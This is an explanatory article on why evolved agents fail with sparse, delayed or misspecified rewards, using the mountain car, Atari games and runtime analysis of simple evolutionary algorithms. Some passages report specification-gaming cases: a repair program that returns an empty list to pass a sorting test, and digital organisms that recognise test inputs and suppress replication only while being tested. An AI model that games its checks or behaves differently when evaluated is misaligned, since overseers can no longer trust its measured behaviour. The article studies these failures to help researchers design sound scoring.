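# Why evolved agents fail when rewards are sparse or delayed, and how their scoring can be repaired

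## What is an evolved agent, and how is it scored?

An evolved agent is a computer program that acts in an environment and gets its behaviour from an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm creates many variants of the program, scores each one by running it in the environment, and breeds the next batch from the best. Researchers have evolved agents to steer robots or play video games, and more recently they have tuned large language models in the same way. The algorithm evolves the agent's policy, the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and evolution changes the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections.

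The researcher conveys the goal to the algorithm only through the score. If the score carries little information, or the wrong information, the population can settle on a useless strategy, often that of doing nothing.

### One generation, step by step

The example is a hypothetical robot with wheels, a gripper and a camera. It must bring a ball back from the far side of a room to a mat by the door within sixty seconds.

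Evolution begins with a population of perhaps a hundred policies whose parameters are random numbers. The rest of the cycle follows the scheme in *Evolutionary robotics* (2015), a review of the field. A program loads one policy's parameters into the robot's controller, puts the robot in the room and runs it until a time limit. This trial is called an episode. During an episode the robot may receive rewards. Each reward is a number assigned to a single time step, such as one point for touching the ball or ten for dropping it on the mat. At the end, the program adds up the rewards to get the policy's fitness, the only number the algorithm uses to compare it with other policies.

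Once every policy has a score, the algorithm selects parents from the high scorers. It makes children by randomly mutating one parent's parameters or randomly recombining those of two parents (crossover). The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget of trials runs out or some policy is good enough.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe a fitness function as a metric that ranks some outcomes above others according to the researcher's goal, so fitness need not be a sum of rewards. Their example for a legged robot is the distance it walks before it falls. In game playing, fitness is usually the sum of rewards. When Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, evolved networks to play Atari games, they used the final game score as fitness.

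The score is also noisy. For example, a bad policy can score well if the ball happens to start near the robot. To account for this, Such and colleagues ran the ten best policies of each generation for thirty extra episodes each before picking the best one.

### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

Two families of method fill in the "select and vary" step differently, and the difference matters later.

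A genetic algorithm keeps a population of individuals. Such and colleagues used a very simple one, with a population of a thousand networks that each had over four million parameters. The top few became parents. To make a child, the algorithm picked one parent at random and added a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to its parameters. It did not use crossover. The last place in the new generation went to an unaltered copy of the best individual, which is called elitism. Scores were used only for ranking, so a policy that beat the cutoff by one point had the same chance of offspring as one that beat it by a thousand.

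An evolution strategy (ES) keeps a single set of parameters, usually written θ, and nudges it. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, each generation draws n random perturbations ε₁ to εₙ. The algorithm adds each one, scaled by a step size σ, to a copy of θ, runs an episode with the result and records the fitness F. Then it moves θ:

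θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The bracket is the sum of the perturbations, each weighted by the resulting fitness.

For example, suppose θ is a single number, 0.5, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. The policies being tested then have parameters 0.6 and 0.4. If they score 3 and 1, the bracket equals 3 − 1 = 2 and the factor in front is 0.05, so θ increases by 0.1, towards the better policy. If both had scored 3, the bracket would have been zero and θ would not have changed.

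Real implementations adjust the raw scores before computing the update. Salimans and colleagues replaced them with ranks, which stops one outlier from dominating the sum. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) rescaled the scores in each generation to an average of zero. They applied essentially the same update to language models with billions of parameters, using only thirty perturbations per generation. Each episode was a written answer that received a single number as its reward.

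Such and colleagues class ES as a gradient-based method because the weighted sum approximates the gradient of fitness, the direction in parameter space in which fitness rises fastest. Their genetic algorithm does not estimate a gradient. A genetic algorithm with elitism can keep one lucky discovery unchanged, whereas ES discards every perturbed policy after its trial and keeps only the shift in θ. ES optimizes the average fitness of the cloud of policies around θ, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a blurred version of the original score. Both methods need some policies to score better than others.

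### How policy gradients differ

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to evolution for this sort of problem, and its policy-gradient methods are the closest relatives of ES. They start from a policy that outputs probabilities: in this situation, drive forward with 70 per cent, turn left with 20, close the gripper with 10. The agent draws an action at every time step. Afterwards the algorithm makes the actions that led to good results more probable and the others less so. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the standard form:

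∇J = average over episodes of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

J is the expected total reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at time t in situation sₜ. Aₜ is that action's advantage, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets as how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in the same situation.

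The reinforcement learning sum has one term per action. If the fetching robot makes ten decisions a second, a full episode contributes 600 terms, and the algorithm needs an estimate of the advantage for each. Finding out which of the 600 decisions earned the reward is the credit assignment problem. The ES sum has one term per policy, with a single score for everything that policy did in its episode. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a plain-language companion to the paper by Salimans and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes a similar contrast in biological terms, in which reinforcement learning strengthens a single action and evolution evaluates whole "patterns of life".

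### Sparse, delayed, rare and end-of-episode rewards

Researchers describe awkward rewards in four ways, and often use one description where they mean another. The distinctions matter because evolutionary methods work well with some of these rewards and badly with others.

A delayed reward comes long after the actions that earned it. For example, the robot grips the ball in the tenth second but gets its points in the fiftieth, when the ball lands on the mat. An end-of-episode reward is given once, when the episode stops. It can still carry a lot of information, for instance if it adds up small achievements from sixty seconds of activity.

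A sparse reward is zero unless the agent's own behaviour meets some condition, which it may never do. For example, a robot might get ten points for a ball on the mat and nothing for anything else. A robot that spins on the spot will then score zero in every episode.

Rare events pose a different problem from sparse rewards. *Policy search with rare significant events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that look for a partner to cooperate with, where most candidates refuse whatever the agent offers. Willing partners seldom appear, but they eventually do regardless of what the agent does, and the policy only determines whether the agent benefits from meeting them. The paper contrasts this with sparse rewards, using the example of a robotic arm that gets no reward until it comes within reach of its target, which may never happen. Longer episodes therefore help when events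 are rare, because they contain more chances, but they don't help a policy that would never meet the condition for a sparse reward.

Published work does not follow these definitions. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) reserves "delayed" for rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode and uses "sparse" for everything between that and immediate rewards. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rewards in language-model training sparse because they come only at the end of a text, and asks why they work so well, noting that they are typically very informative. This is less puzzling under the definitions used here, because these are end-of-episode rewards, and the text gets a score whether or not the model has reached some special condition.

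Timing and sparsity are separate properties of rewards, as shown most clearly by the artificial test tasks in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026). The best action is known at every step, and the reward for a step measures how closely the agent's action matches it. One setting makes rewards sparse by counting any step reward at or below a threshold as zero. Another delays rewards by adding them up and delivering the total every k steps, or when the episode reaches its time limit.

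The payout interval does not affect an evolutionary algorithm that sums rewards, because the same behaviour over a full-length episode earns the same total whether the reward arrives in one instalment or fifty. The threshold does change the total, and if it is high enough, every early policy may total zero.

Reward frequency alone is also not enough to predict the effect of an exploration bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares three tasks with equally infrequent rewards. The same bonus widened the differences between network designs on one task, reduced them on another and eliminated them on the third.

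This confusion affects what people claim about evolution. OpenAI announced that ES "does not suffer in settings with sparse rewards", which is fair if "sparse" refers to when rewards arrive. But in the same announcement, OpenAI concedes a difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level requires the player to get a key. A network with random parameters is very unlikely to get the key, while pressing buttons at random occasionally succeeds. This reward is sparse in the strict sense, and here ES seems to do worse than methods that explore by taking random actions.

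### Three ways a score can fail

With these terms in place, the failures sort into three kinds, and the fetching robot can suffer all of them.

Suppose first that the robot gets one point if the ball is on the mat at the end and zero otherwise. Nothing is wrong with what this score asks for. But a hundred random policies will very probably all score zero, and then the score is flat: there are no differences to select on. The genetic algorithm picks its parents by lottery. The ES update, with every F equal to zero, leaves θ where it was. (When this happens in the first generation, researchers speak of the bootstrap problem.)

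Salimans and colleagues state that ES can improve θ only if some members of the population achieve a better return than others. In some Atari games they had trouble meeting this condition because their randomly perturbed networks tended to take one particular action whatever was on the screen. They dealt with this by adding a normalisation step that made the network's output more sensitive to small differences in the image, and they left the game's scoring unchanged. How flat the scores are therefore depends on the range of behaviour in the population as well as on the fitness function.

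Suppose the robot also earns one point for every metre by which it ends up closer to the ball, on top of a hundred for a ball on the mat. The policies' scores now differ, so selection can favour some over others. But if a long wall crosses the room, with a gap at one end, the policies that drive straight at the ball and stop against the wall outscore those that wander off towards the gap, because the way round begins by leading away from the ball. This score is deceptive. A robot that fetches the ball would still score highest, but the small improvements on which selection acts lead to policies that stop at the wall. Such and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning generally, where a reward can encourage actions that keep an agent from finding the best behaviour. *Evolutionary robotics* goes further and questions the assumption behind most fitness functions in its field,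 that rising performance leads towards the behaviour the designer wants.

The third score is meant to encourage fetching by adding ten points each time the ball rolls onto the mat. The policy with the highest score brings the ball to the edge of the mat once, then nudges it on and off for the rest of the minute. The score is misspecified because the behaviour that maximises it is not the intended one.

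Lehman and colleagues collected many real cases in which evolution produced high scores without the behavior researchers wanted. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. In another case, researchers used an evolutionary program to repair faulty sorting software and scored it on whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

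The three failures can look alike because in each the robot does not do its job. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask which policy would score best. Under the flat and deceptive scores, it is the policy the designer wanted, and evolution might still find it through more trials, larger mutations or luck. Under the misspecified score, it is the nudging, and a larger population would only find it sooner.

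## Why does doing nothing so often win?

Many tasks penalize effort, and success in them is rare. A robot may lose points for the energy its motors use, and a game player for running into things. An agent that stays still avoids both penalties. Early in evolution almost no policy succeeds, so the best scores often go to the policies that do the least, and these become the parents of the next generation. Inaction is then a local optimum, because every small change to the policy lowers the score, even though a very different policy would score far higher.

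### When trying pays

Suppose that trying costs C points per episode, that success pays R points, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. Inaction costs nothing and earns nothing. The average score for trying is pR − C, which is above zero only if

p > C/R

Suppose the fetching robot gets 100 points for a ball on the mat. If it loses 5 points for the energy used in crossing the room, it must succeed more than one time in twenty to score better on average than it would by staying still, and if it loses 50 points, it must succeed more than half the time. A policy that brings the ball back in one episode out of ten would be a promising start in either case, but with the larger deduction it scores worse on average than one that never moves.

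When no policy succeeds, p is zero and any penalty for effort, however small, gives inaction the highest score. Selection then favours policies that do less. Without the penalty, all policies would score the same and the population would drift at random.

### The mountain car

The standard example is a car in a valley that has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the definition in a widely used library of test environments, traces the task to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis. At each time step the agent observes the car's position and velocity and chooses a force between −1 and 1. The velocity then changes as follows:

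new velocity = velocity + 0.0015 × force − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the car's speed per step, while gravity takes away 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope. The car therefore can't drive straight up. It has to back up the left-hand slope, roll down, and repeat until it has enough speed.

The agent loses 0.1 times the square of the force at every step and gains 100 on reaching the flag. The episode ends at the flag or after 999 steps.

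A policy that never applies any force scores exactly 0. A policy that picks its force uniformly at random between −1 and 1 has an average squared force of one third, so over a full episode it loses about 0.1 × 1/3 × 999 = 33 points. With C = 33 and R = 100, it would have to reach the flag in roughly one episode out of three to match the policy that does nothing. The exact figure is a little lower, because reaching the flag ends the episode and stops the penalty. Independent random pushes mostly cancel out, so the random policy will reach the flag far less often than that.

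The intended behaviour scores much better than either. A car that always pushes in the direction it is already moving builds up speed quickly. If it reaches the goal in 100 steps at full force, it loses 10 points and finishes with 90.

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measured how hard it is to find such a policy by luck, without any learning. They drew 10,000 small networks per design with random parameters and ran each for twenty episodes. Among networks with two hidden layers and bias units (constants added to each neuron's input), the best averaged 74, but the 99.9th percentile was zero, so at most about ten in 10,000 beat a car that never moves. Without bias units, the best averaged 96 and the 99.9th percentile rose to 73.5. Networks with no hidden layer never beat zero, with or without bias units. Oller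 and colleagues describe the vast majority of policies as caught in a large local optimum.

### Why an evolution strategy drifts towards zero force

An ES moves its parameters θ towards higher average fitness among the policies sampled around θ. That average is 100 × p(θ) − C(θ), where p(θ) is the share of these policies that reach the flag and C(θ) is their average penalty for using force. If a change in θ adds one point to the average penalty, it must also raise the success rate by at least one percentage point, or average fitness falls. If none of the sampled policies reaches the flag, the first term is zero everywhere nearby, and the ES can improve fitness only by using less force.

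The simplest case is a policy with a single parameter θ that applies the same force at every step. A constant force never gets the car to the flag, so the score is −99.9 × θ². If θ starts at 0.5 and we test 0.6 and 0.4, as in the earlier example of an ES update, the scores are about −36 and −16. With a learning rate of 0.001, the update lowers θ by 0.1, to 0.4. The next generation lowers it to 0.32, and each later one lowers it by a fifth of its current value. After ten generations the force is about 0.05 and the car is nearly at rest.

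With raw scores, a single success in the cloud could pull strongly the other way, since 90 is so much larger than the other scores. But most implementations convert scores to ranks first. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) set out the arithmetic in *Back to Basics* for two versions of ES that they ran on Atari games with 798 perturbed policies per generation.

In the version by Salimans and colleagues, the weights are evenly spaced ranks between 0 and 1. The top policy gets only 1/798 more weight than the runner-up, whether it won by 90 points or by a hundredth of a point. The older "canonical" version takes a weighted average of the fifty best perturbations. Its formula gives the winner about 8 per cent of the weight. On the mountain car, the other 92 per cent would go to the 49 failures that had used the least force. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that ranking makes the search less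 likely to fall into a local optimum early on, but here it limits the influence of the very outlier the researcher is looking for.

### How one success can be enough for a genetic algorithm

In a genetic algorithm with elitism, a policy that reaches the flag and scores 80 ranks above every policy that leaves the car parked. It stays in the population, and its mutated children start from a policy that already works. The average score of its neighbours doesn't matter. Its reward only has to exceed its penalties in that episode, which is a much easier condition to meet than p > C/R.

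The important quantity is instead the chance that at least one policy in the population succeeds. If a random policy succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N for a population of N. For p = 0.001, which is about the most that the networks with bias units could achieve, the chance is 10 per cent with a population of 100 and 63 per cent with a population of 1,000.

This works best when a policy succeeds because of lucky parameters, since it would then succeed again. A policy can also get lucky in a single episode, for example because the car started in a good position. Suppose that in a population of 1,000 cars, half sit still and half push erratically, with a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the flag in any episode. The pushers average about −28, but around 25 of them succeed in each generation and score about 67 or more. If the algorithm runs one episode per policy and picks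 the top twenty as parents, it will usually pick only pushers. If it averages thirty episodes per policy, the pushers' scores will be close to −28 and all the parents will be parked cars. Averaging protects the algorithm against flukes, but it also brings back the condition p > C/R.

*Adaptive Genomic Evolution of Neural Network Topologies (AGENT) for State-to-Action Mapping* (2019) deals with lucky starts differently, by requiring a network to earn a threshold reward in one episode before it can go on to the next. The method evolves both the network's structure and its parameters. On the mountain car with the official reward, it scored better than published results for DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement learning method, but needed more steps.

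### Which methods escape in practice?

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019) give the clearest comparison in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization*. They used a mountain car task with a reward of 1 for reaching the flag, a small penalty for force and a limit of 100 steps, so inaction again scores zero. They gave each method the same total number of steps and ran it twenty times. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.0 at one setting and −0.024 at the other. A genetic algorithm that carried its top three policies over unchanged averaged 0.80 with a population of 100, 0.89 with 500 and 0.94 with 1,000. The larger populations ran for fewer generations, so on this task trying many policies at once worked better than refining a few.

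The genetic algorithm did not always escape the local optimum. On a walking task with the same kind of reward, its best average was 0.23. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how parents are chosen. If all the parents are close to the local optimum, nearly all their children are too. A child that mutates in the right direction scores worse at first, so it does not become a parent. They found that a poor first generation often causes this problem. Their method keeps all earlier policies in a tree and switches to less explored branches when one branch stops improving. It reached the flag in every mountain car run and averaged 0.56 on the walking task at its best setting.

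Their experiment did not include an ES, so it supports the argument about averages only by analogy. There is also evidence against the argument. In *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, de Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016) tested CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which adjusts the shape of its cloud as it searches, on a mountain car with the same reward figures as Gymnasium's. They say the reward creates a "strong local optimum" at not moving, which tests how well each method explores. CMA-ES learned to reach the flag, although it needed many more steps than DDPG.

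They had even made the trap harder to escape by shrinking the final reward for CMA-ES by 1 per cent for every step taken, to encourage quick solutions. A car that arrived after 200 steps would have received about 13 points instead of 100, less than the 20 points it would have lost by using full force. An ES can therefore get out of the trap, at least with a network of 51 parameters and a wide initial cloud. The drift towards zero force is a strong tendency when the cloud contains few or no successes, and a wider cloud contains more.

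Other learning methods can fall into the same trap. *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020) describes networks trained by ordinary backpropagation on the continuous mountain car. In many runs, they got stuck at zero force. In a few runs, the network happened to reach the goal in an early episode, then learned quickly and ended with a score above 90. Adding more randomness to the actions did not prevent the failures. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the learned policies also ended up either at the goal or at the bottom of the valley.

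### Ending the episode early

A penalty for using force makes doing nothing attractive, but a penalty for time doesn't, because it applies whether the agent acts or not. In the discrete version of the task, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the agent loses one point per step for up to 200 steps, and the episode ends early only if it reaches the flag. Every policy that fails scores exactly −200, so doing nothing has no advantage over a failed attempt, but the scores also don't distinguish better failures from worse ones. Oller and colleagues tried random networks with bias units on this version, and about 99.9 per cent or more scored −200.

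A time penalty creates a new trap if the agent can end the episode without succeeding. Imagine that the wall at the left-hand edge of the valley is a cliff, and that a car can drive off it by step 40, for a score of −40. Oller and colleagues take −110 as the score of a solved task. The scoring is therefore misspecified, because a car that drives off the cliff beats one that reaches the flag with a score of −110.

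If a fall carries a 100-point penalty, it scores −140, which is worse than reaching the flag but better than the −200 that every other failure gets. The score is then deceptive, so the first cars to find the cliff take over the population, and later generations improve their scores by reaching the edge sooner.

The general condition is simple. Let each step cost c points, let the time limit be T steps, and let the agent be able to end the episode at step t for a one-off charge D. Quitting beats running out the clock whenever

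D < c × (T − t)

In the example, the charge for falling has to exceed 160 before a car does better by staying in the valley.

### Staying in one place

Inaction doesn't have to score zero. In some games an agent can move to a good spot, stay there and earn points steadily. If parking earns S points per episode, the condition for trying something else becomes p > (C + S)/R, so a comfortable spot makes the trap deeper. (The same applies to simulated walkers that stand still to collect a bonus for staying upright, and to idle members of a team whose partners earn the shared score.)

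Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, found that the same parked strategy had opposite results in two Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Centipede, the player shoots at descending insects. Milano and Nolfi trained agents with the ES of Salimans and colleagues and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, and repeated each experiment ten times.

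| Game | ES, average score | PPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30 | 350.4 |
| Centipede | 26,046.5 | 4,182 |

In both games the ES agents moved to one position and stayed there for most of the game, while the PPO agents moved around. Milano and Nolfi attribute this difference to where each method adds noise. ES perturbs the parameters and then lets the policy act with little or no noise, so an agent can hold a position exactly. PPO adds strong noise to every action, especially early in training, so its agents keep getting moved out of position. In Breakout they have to learn to hit the ball from many positions, which forces them to find a better strategy, but in Centipede the noise keeps them from using a very good one.

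In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) evolved small programs that read the screen and chose an action, and some of these also found the parked strategy in Centipede. One program from early in evolution ignored the screen and chose "down, left and fire" at every step, which took it to the bottom left corner, where few enemies come. Later programs dodged approaching enemies, but most went back to this routine afterwards. The evolved programs averaged 24,708 points, about twice the score of a professional human tester. Wilson and colleagues argue that measuring fitness over a whole episode favours such strategies, because a simple action that does well on average can beat a more complex policy that is still imperfect.

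Evolved agents can do better than parking in Centipede, however. Tangled program graphs, another evolutionary method in their comparison, scored 34,732. An ES doesn't always score low in Breakout either. In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiments, two of the three canonical ES runs averaged 106 and 80 after the longer training period. Scores varied so much between episodes that the same network must sometimes have scored far above its average.

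Adding noise to the actions might discourage parking. Milano and Nolfi tested such noise with ES on three simulated walking tasks. A very small amount improved the results on two tasks and made no significant difference on the third, while noise as strong as PPO's made the results worse on all three. They did not report the same test on Breakout, so it is unclear whether noise weak enough for ES to tolerate would be strong enough to stop agents from parking the bat.

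### Zero as the best score in the table

In the Atari game Pitfall, evolved agents probably score zero by avoiding penalties. The player looks for treasure in a jungle and loses points by falling into holes or touching rolling logs. Wilson and colleagues evolved programs that scored 0 in all five runs. HyperNEAT, an older method that evolves neural networks, also scored 0 in the results they collected. The five deep reinforcement learning agents in their comparison scored between −14.8 and −186.7. Zero was therefore the best result of any artificial player in the comparison, although it means the agent made no net gain from treasure.

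Wilson and colleagues report these scores without describing how the programs behaved, so the avoidance is an inference. It is a reasonable one because negative scores are easy to get in this game, and a player that kept finding treasure and losing points would be unlikely to score exactly zero in every run.

The same programs also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, but for a different reason. That game has no comparable penalties to avoid, and the agents failed to reach the first reward. A zero can therefore mean either that an agent has learned to avoid penalties or that it has learned nothing.

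### When the score asks for inaction

In some of the best-known stories about idle evolved agents, doing nothing scores well because of a mistake in the scoring, not because rewards are rare. Lehman and colleagues list several of these among their cases of misspecified fitness functions.

GenProg, the program-repair system that produced the empty list in the sorting test, also produced programs that slept forever. In that project, the researchers wanted to stop evolved programs from running out of control, so they added a limit on processor use to the fitness function. The sleeping programs never reached the limit because they performed no computation.

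Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the high scorers were tall, rigid towers that did not move. He then scored creatures by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and evolution produced tall creatures that tipped over and swung their feet into the air.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, adapt to high mutation rates. To do this, he had to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again.

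Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test, then replicated quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

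The sleeping programs, the towers and the organisms that stopped replicating were all doing what the score or the test favoured, so more frequent rewards would not have helped. The remedy was to change what the researchers measured. On the mountain car, by contrast, the highest-scoring policy does reach the flag, but it is hard to find.

### Score a do-nothing policy first

The simplest check, before evolving anything, is to score a policy that does nothing. This takes a few episodes and no training. The researcher runs the policy with the same scoring code, time limit and starting conditions that evolution will use, and records the score.

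The score for doing nothing becomes useful when compared with the scores of a sample of random policies and of a crude hand-written policy that does the task. On the continuous mountain car, doing nothing scores 0, random force scores about −33, and pushing in the direction of motion scores perhaps 90. Doing nothing beats almost everything in the first generation, so the population will probably drift towards it, but the intended behaviour still scores best. If doing nothing had also outscored the hand-written policy, the fitness function would need correcting before any evolution began. If doing nothing and all the random policies score the same, as they nearly always do on the discrete mountain car, there are no differences in score for selection to act on.

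Oller and colleagues' procedure is a good model for the random sample. It covered five standard control tasks and three network designs in under twenty hours on a single 32-core machine. They used 10,000 networks per design to map the whole distribution of scores. A few hundred are enough to see whether inaction beats most of them, though a sample that small could easily miss the rare successes.

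In games, "doing nothing" should include holding down any single button. The Atari emulator has eighteen legal actions, including no action, so there are at most eighteen such policies to test. The corner strategy in Centipede is one of them. A researcher who knows its score can tell whether an evolved player has learned anything beyond it.

The same check also works for programs and simulated creatures. An empty program would have stayed within GenProg's processor limit, a motionless tower would have scored well on Krcah's first jumping test, and an organism that never replicated would have passed Ofria's filter.

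## What happens when no agent in the first generation scores?

On the discrete mountain car, nearly every random network gets the same score, so evolution faces the bootstrap problem and may never get started.

### What the algorithm does with a tie

When all hundred policies for the fetching robot score zero, a genetic algorithm picks its parents at random, and it does so in every generation until some policy scores. The population still changes without improving, because in each generation some policies leave no descendants purely by chance. Biologists call this random drift. With twenty random parents per generation, any two policies have a one-in-twenty chance of sharing a parent. By a standard calculation from population genetics, it then takes roughly forty generations until the whole population descends from a single member of the first one. The policies are by then mostly variations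 on that ancestor, which scored no better than the rest.

An ES's response to a tie depends on how it treats the raw scores. If every F is zero, θ stays where it is and the next generation is sampled from the same distribution. If every F is −200, the update is proportional to −200 times a sum of random numbers. With 100 independent perturbations of a single parameter, that sum typically has a magnitude of about 10. For σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, θ then jumps by about 2, or twenty times σ, in a direction unrelated to the task.

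Subtracting the average score first, as Qiu and colleagues do, brings the update back to zero. Ranking the scores may not, because sorting puts tied scores in an arbitrary order. Unless the program gives ties the same rank, that order produces random weights, and θ changes at random.

Scores and behaviour across runs distinguish the flat case from the preference for inaction on the continuous mountain car, though the car fails to reach the flag in both. When force is penalised, scores rise from about −33 towards 0, and separate runs converge on the same idle behaviour. Under a flat score, separate runs drift to different behaviours. Waiting is more worthwhile in the flat case, because a drifting population keeps trying new policies and may find one that succeeds, whereas selection for idleness leaves fewer and fewer active policies that could succeed by chance.

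### How long luck takes

If a random policy succeeds with probability p, a researcher must test an average of 1/p policies to find the first success. But after 1/p tests there is still a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing, and it takes about 3/p tests to be 95 per cent sure of a success.

On the discrete mountain car, p may be close to one in a thousand, so a genetic algorithm can wait for a random policy to score. But the wait grows very quickly with the number of things that must go right together. Suppose a policy must make 30 binary choices correctly, and a random policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Then p is 1/2³⁰, and the average wait is about 1.07 billion policies. At sixty seconds per policy, the fetching robot would need about 2,000 years. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in about 18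 hours, but ten more choices would raise that to about two years.

The number of choices here is the number of things the parameters have to get right independently, not the number of actions in an episode. A car that always pushes in its direction of motion makes a hundred or more correct pushes in a row, but they all follow from one simple rule that a small network can implement by chance. Counting actions therefore overstates the difficulty for methods that search over parameters. The number of independent choices is hard to know in advance, so the practical way to estimate p is to run a sample of random policies.

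### Needle, Trap and LeadingOnes

The calculation so far assumes blind guessing. Evolution can do much better or much worse than that, depending on how failed agents are scored. Theorists have calculated this effect exactly for a very simple method, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one parent, a string of n bits representing the agent's n binary choices. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy unless the copy scores worse.

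Three standard test functions have the same best string, with every choice right, but score the other strings differently.

| Function | Score | Comparable task for the robot | Expected evaluations | For n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 1 if every choice is right, otherwise 0 | One point for a ball on the mat, nothing else | about 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 1.7 billion |
| Trap | Higher for each wrong choice, but highest of all if every choice is right | Each necessary action costs energy, and only the full sequence pays | order of nⁿ | order of 10⁴⁴ |
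| LeadingOnes | Number of right choices before the first wrong one | A point for each milestone, in a fixed order | about 0.86 n² | 768 |

The Needle function isolates the bootstrap problem. Every string except the best one has the same score, so the algorithm accepts every copy and, as *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes it, takes an undirected random walk until it hits the target. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, gives the expected time as 2ⁿ divided by (1 − 1/e), apart from lower-order terms, and credits the result to Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer (1999), who stated it for optimisation without selection. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) points out that this is equivalent to optimising Needle.

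The factor of 1.58 arises because about 37 per cent of the copies have no bit flipped, and testing them again is a waste. Apart from changing that share, the mutation rate has little effect on a population on a plateau. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* concludes that the mutation rate, and even the kind of mutation, matters less while an algorithm is crossing a plateau.

Selection makes things worse on Trap because the score rewards each step away from the goal, so the algorithm almost always ends up at the string with every choice wrong. From there, any partial correction scores worse, and the algorithm rejects it. It can escape only by flipping all n bits in one mutation, which has probability 1/nⁿ. The algorithm needs at most nⁿ evaluations on average for any function, because any string can mutate into the best one with probability at least 1/nⁿ. Doerr credits both this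 limit and the proof that Trap reaches it to *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2002).

Trap corresponds to the preference for inaction, with the robot dropping the necessary actions one at a time to save energy.

LeadingOnes gives credit for a partial success. Suppose the robot earns a point for leaving its corner, another for passing the gap in the wall, another for touching the ball, and so on, and cannot earn a later point without the earlier ones. If i choices are already right, an improvement requires a mutation that flips the next bit and leaves those i alone. The average wait for this is n × (1 − 1/n)⁻ⁱ evaluations, which is between n and about 2.7n. Only about half of the choices need such a wait, because the bits further along are still random and half of them are right by luck when their turn comes. Adding up the waits gives

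(n² − n)/2 × ((1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ − 1)

which is the expected time that *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) lists among the known results for this algorithm. For n = 30 it comes to 768. Böttcher, Doerr and Neumann (2010), in *Optimal fixed and adaptive mutation rates for the LeadingOnes problem*, proved the exact formula for any mutation rate and found that 1/n is not the best choice. A rate of about 1.59/n lowers the time from 0.86 n² to 0.77 n², or from about 770 evaluations to about 690 for n = 30.

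LeadingOnes is not an easy function by the standards of this theory. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), Rudolph designed it to disprove a conjecture that the algorithm needs only about n log n evaluations on any function with a single peak. When n = 30, the algorithm still needs about two million times fewer evaluations on LeadingOnes than on Needle.

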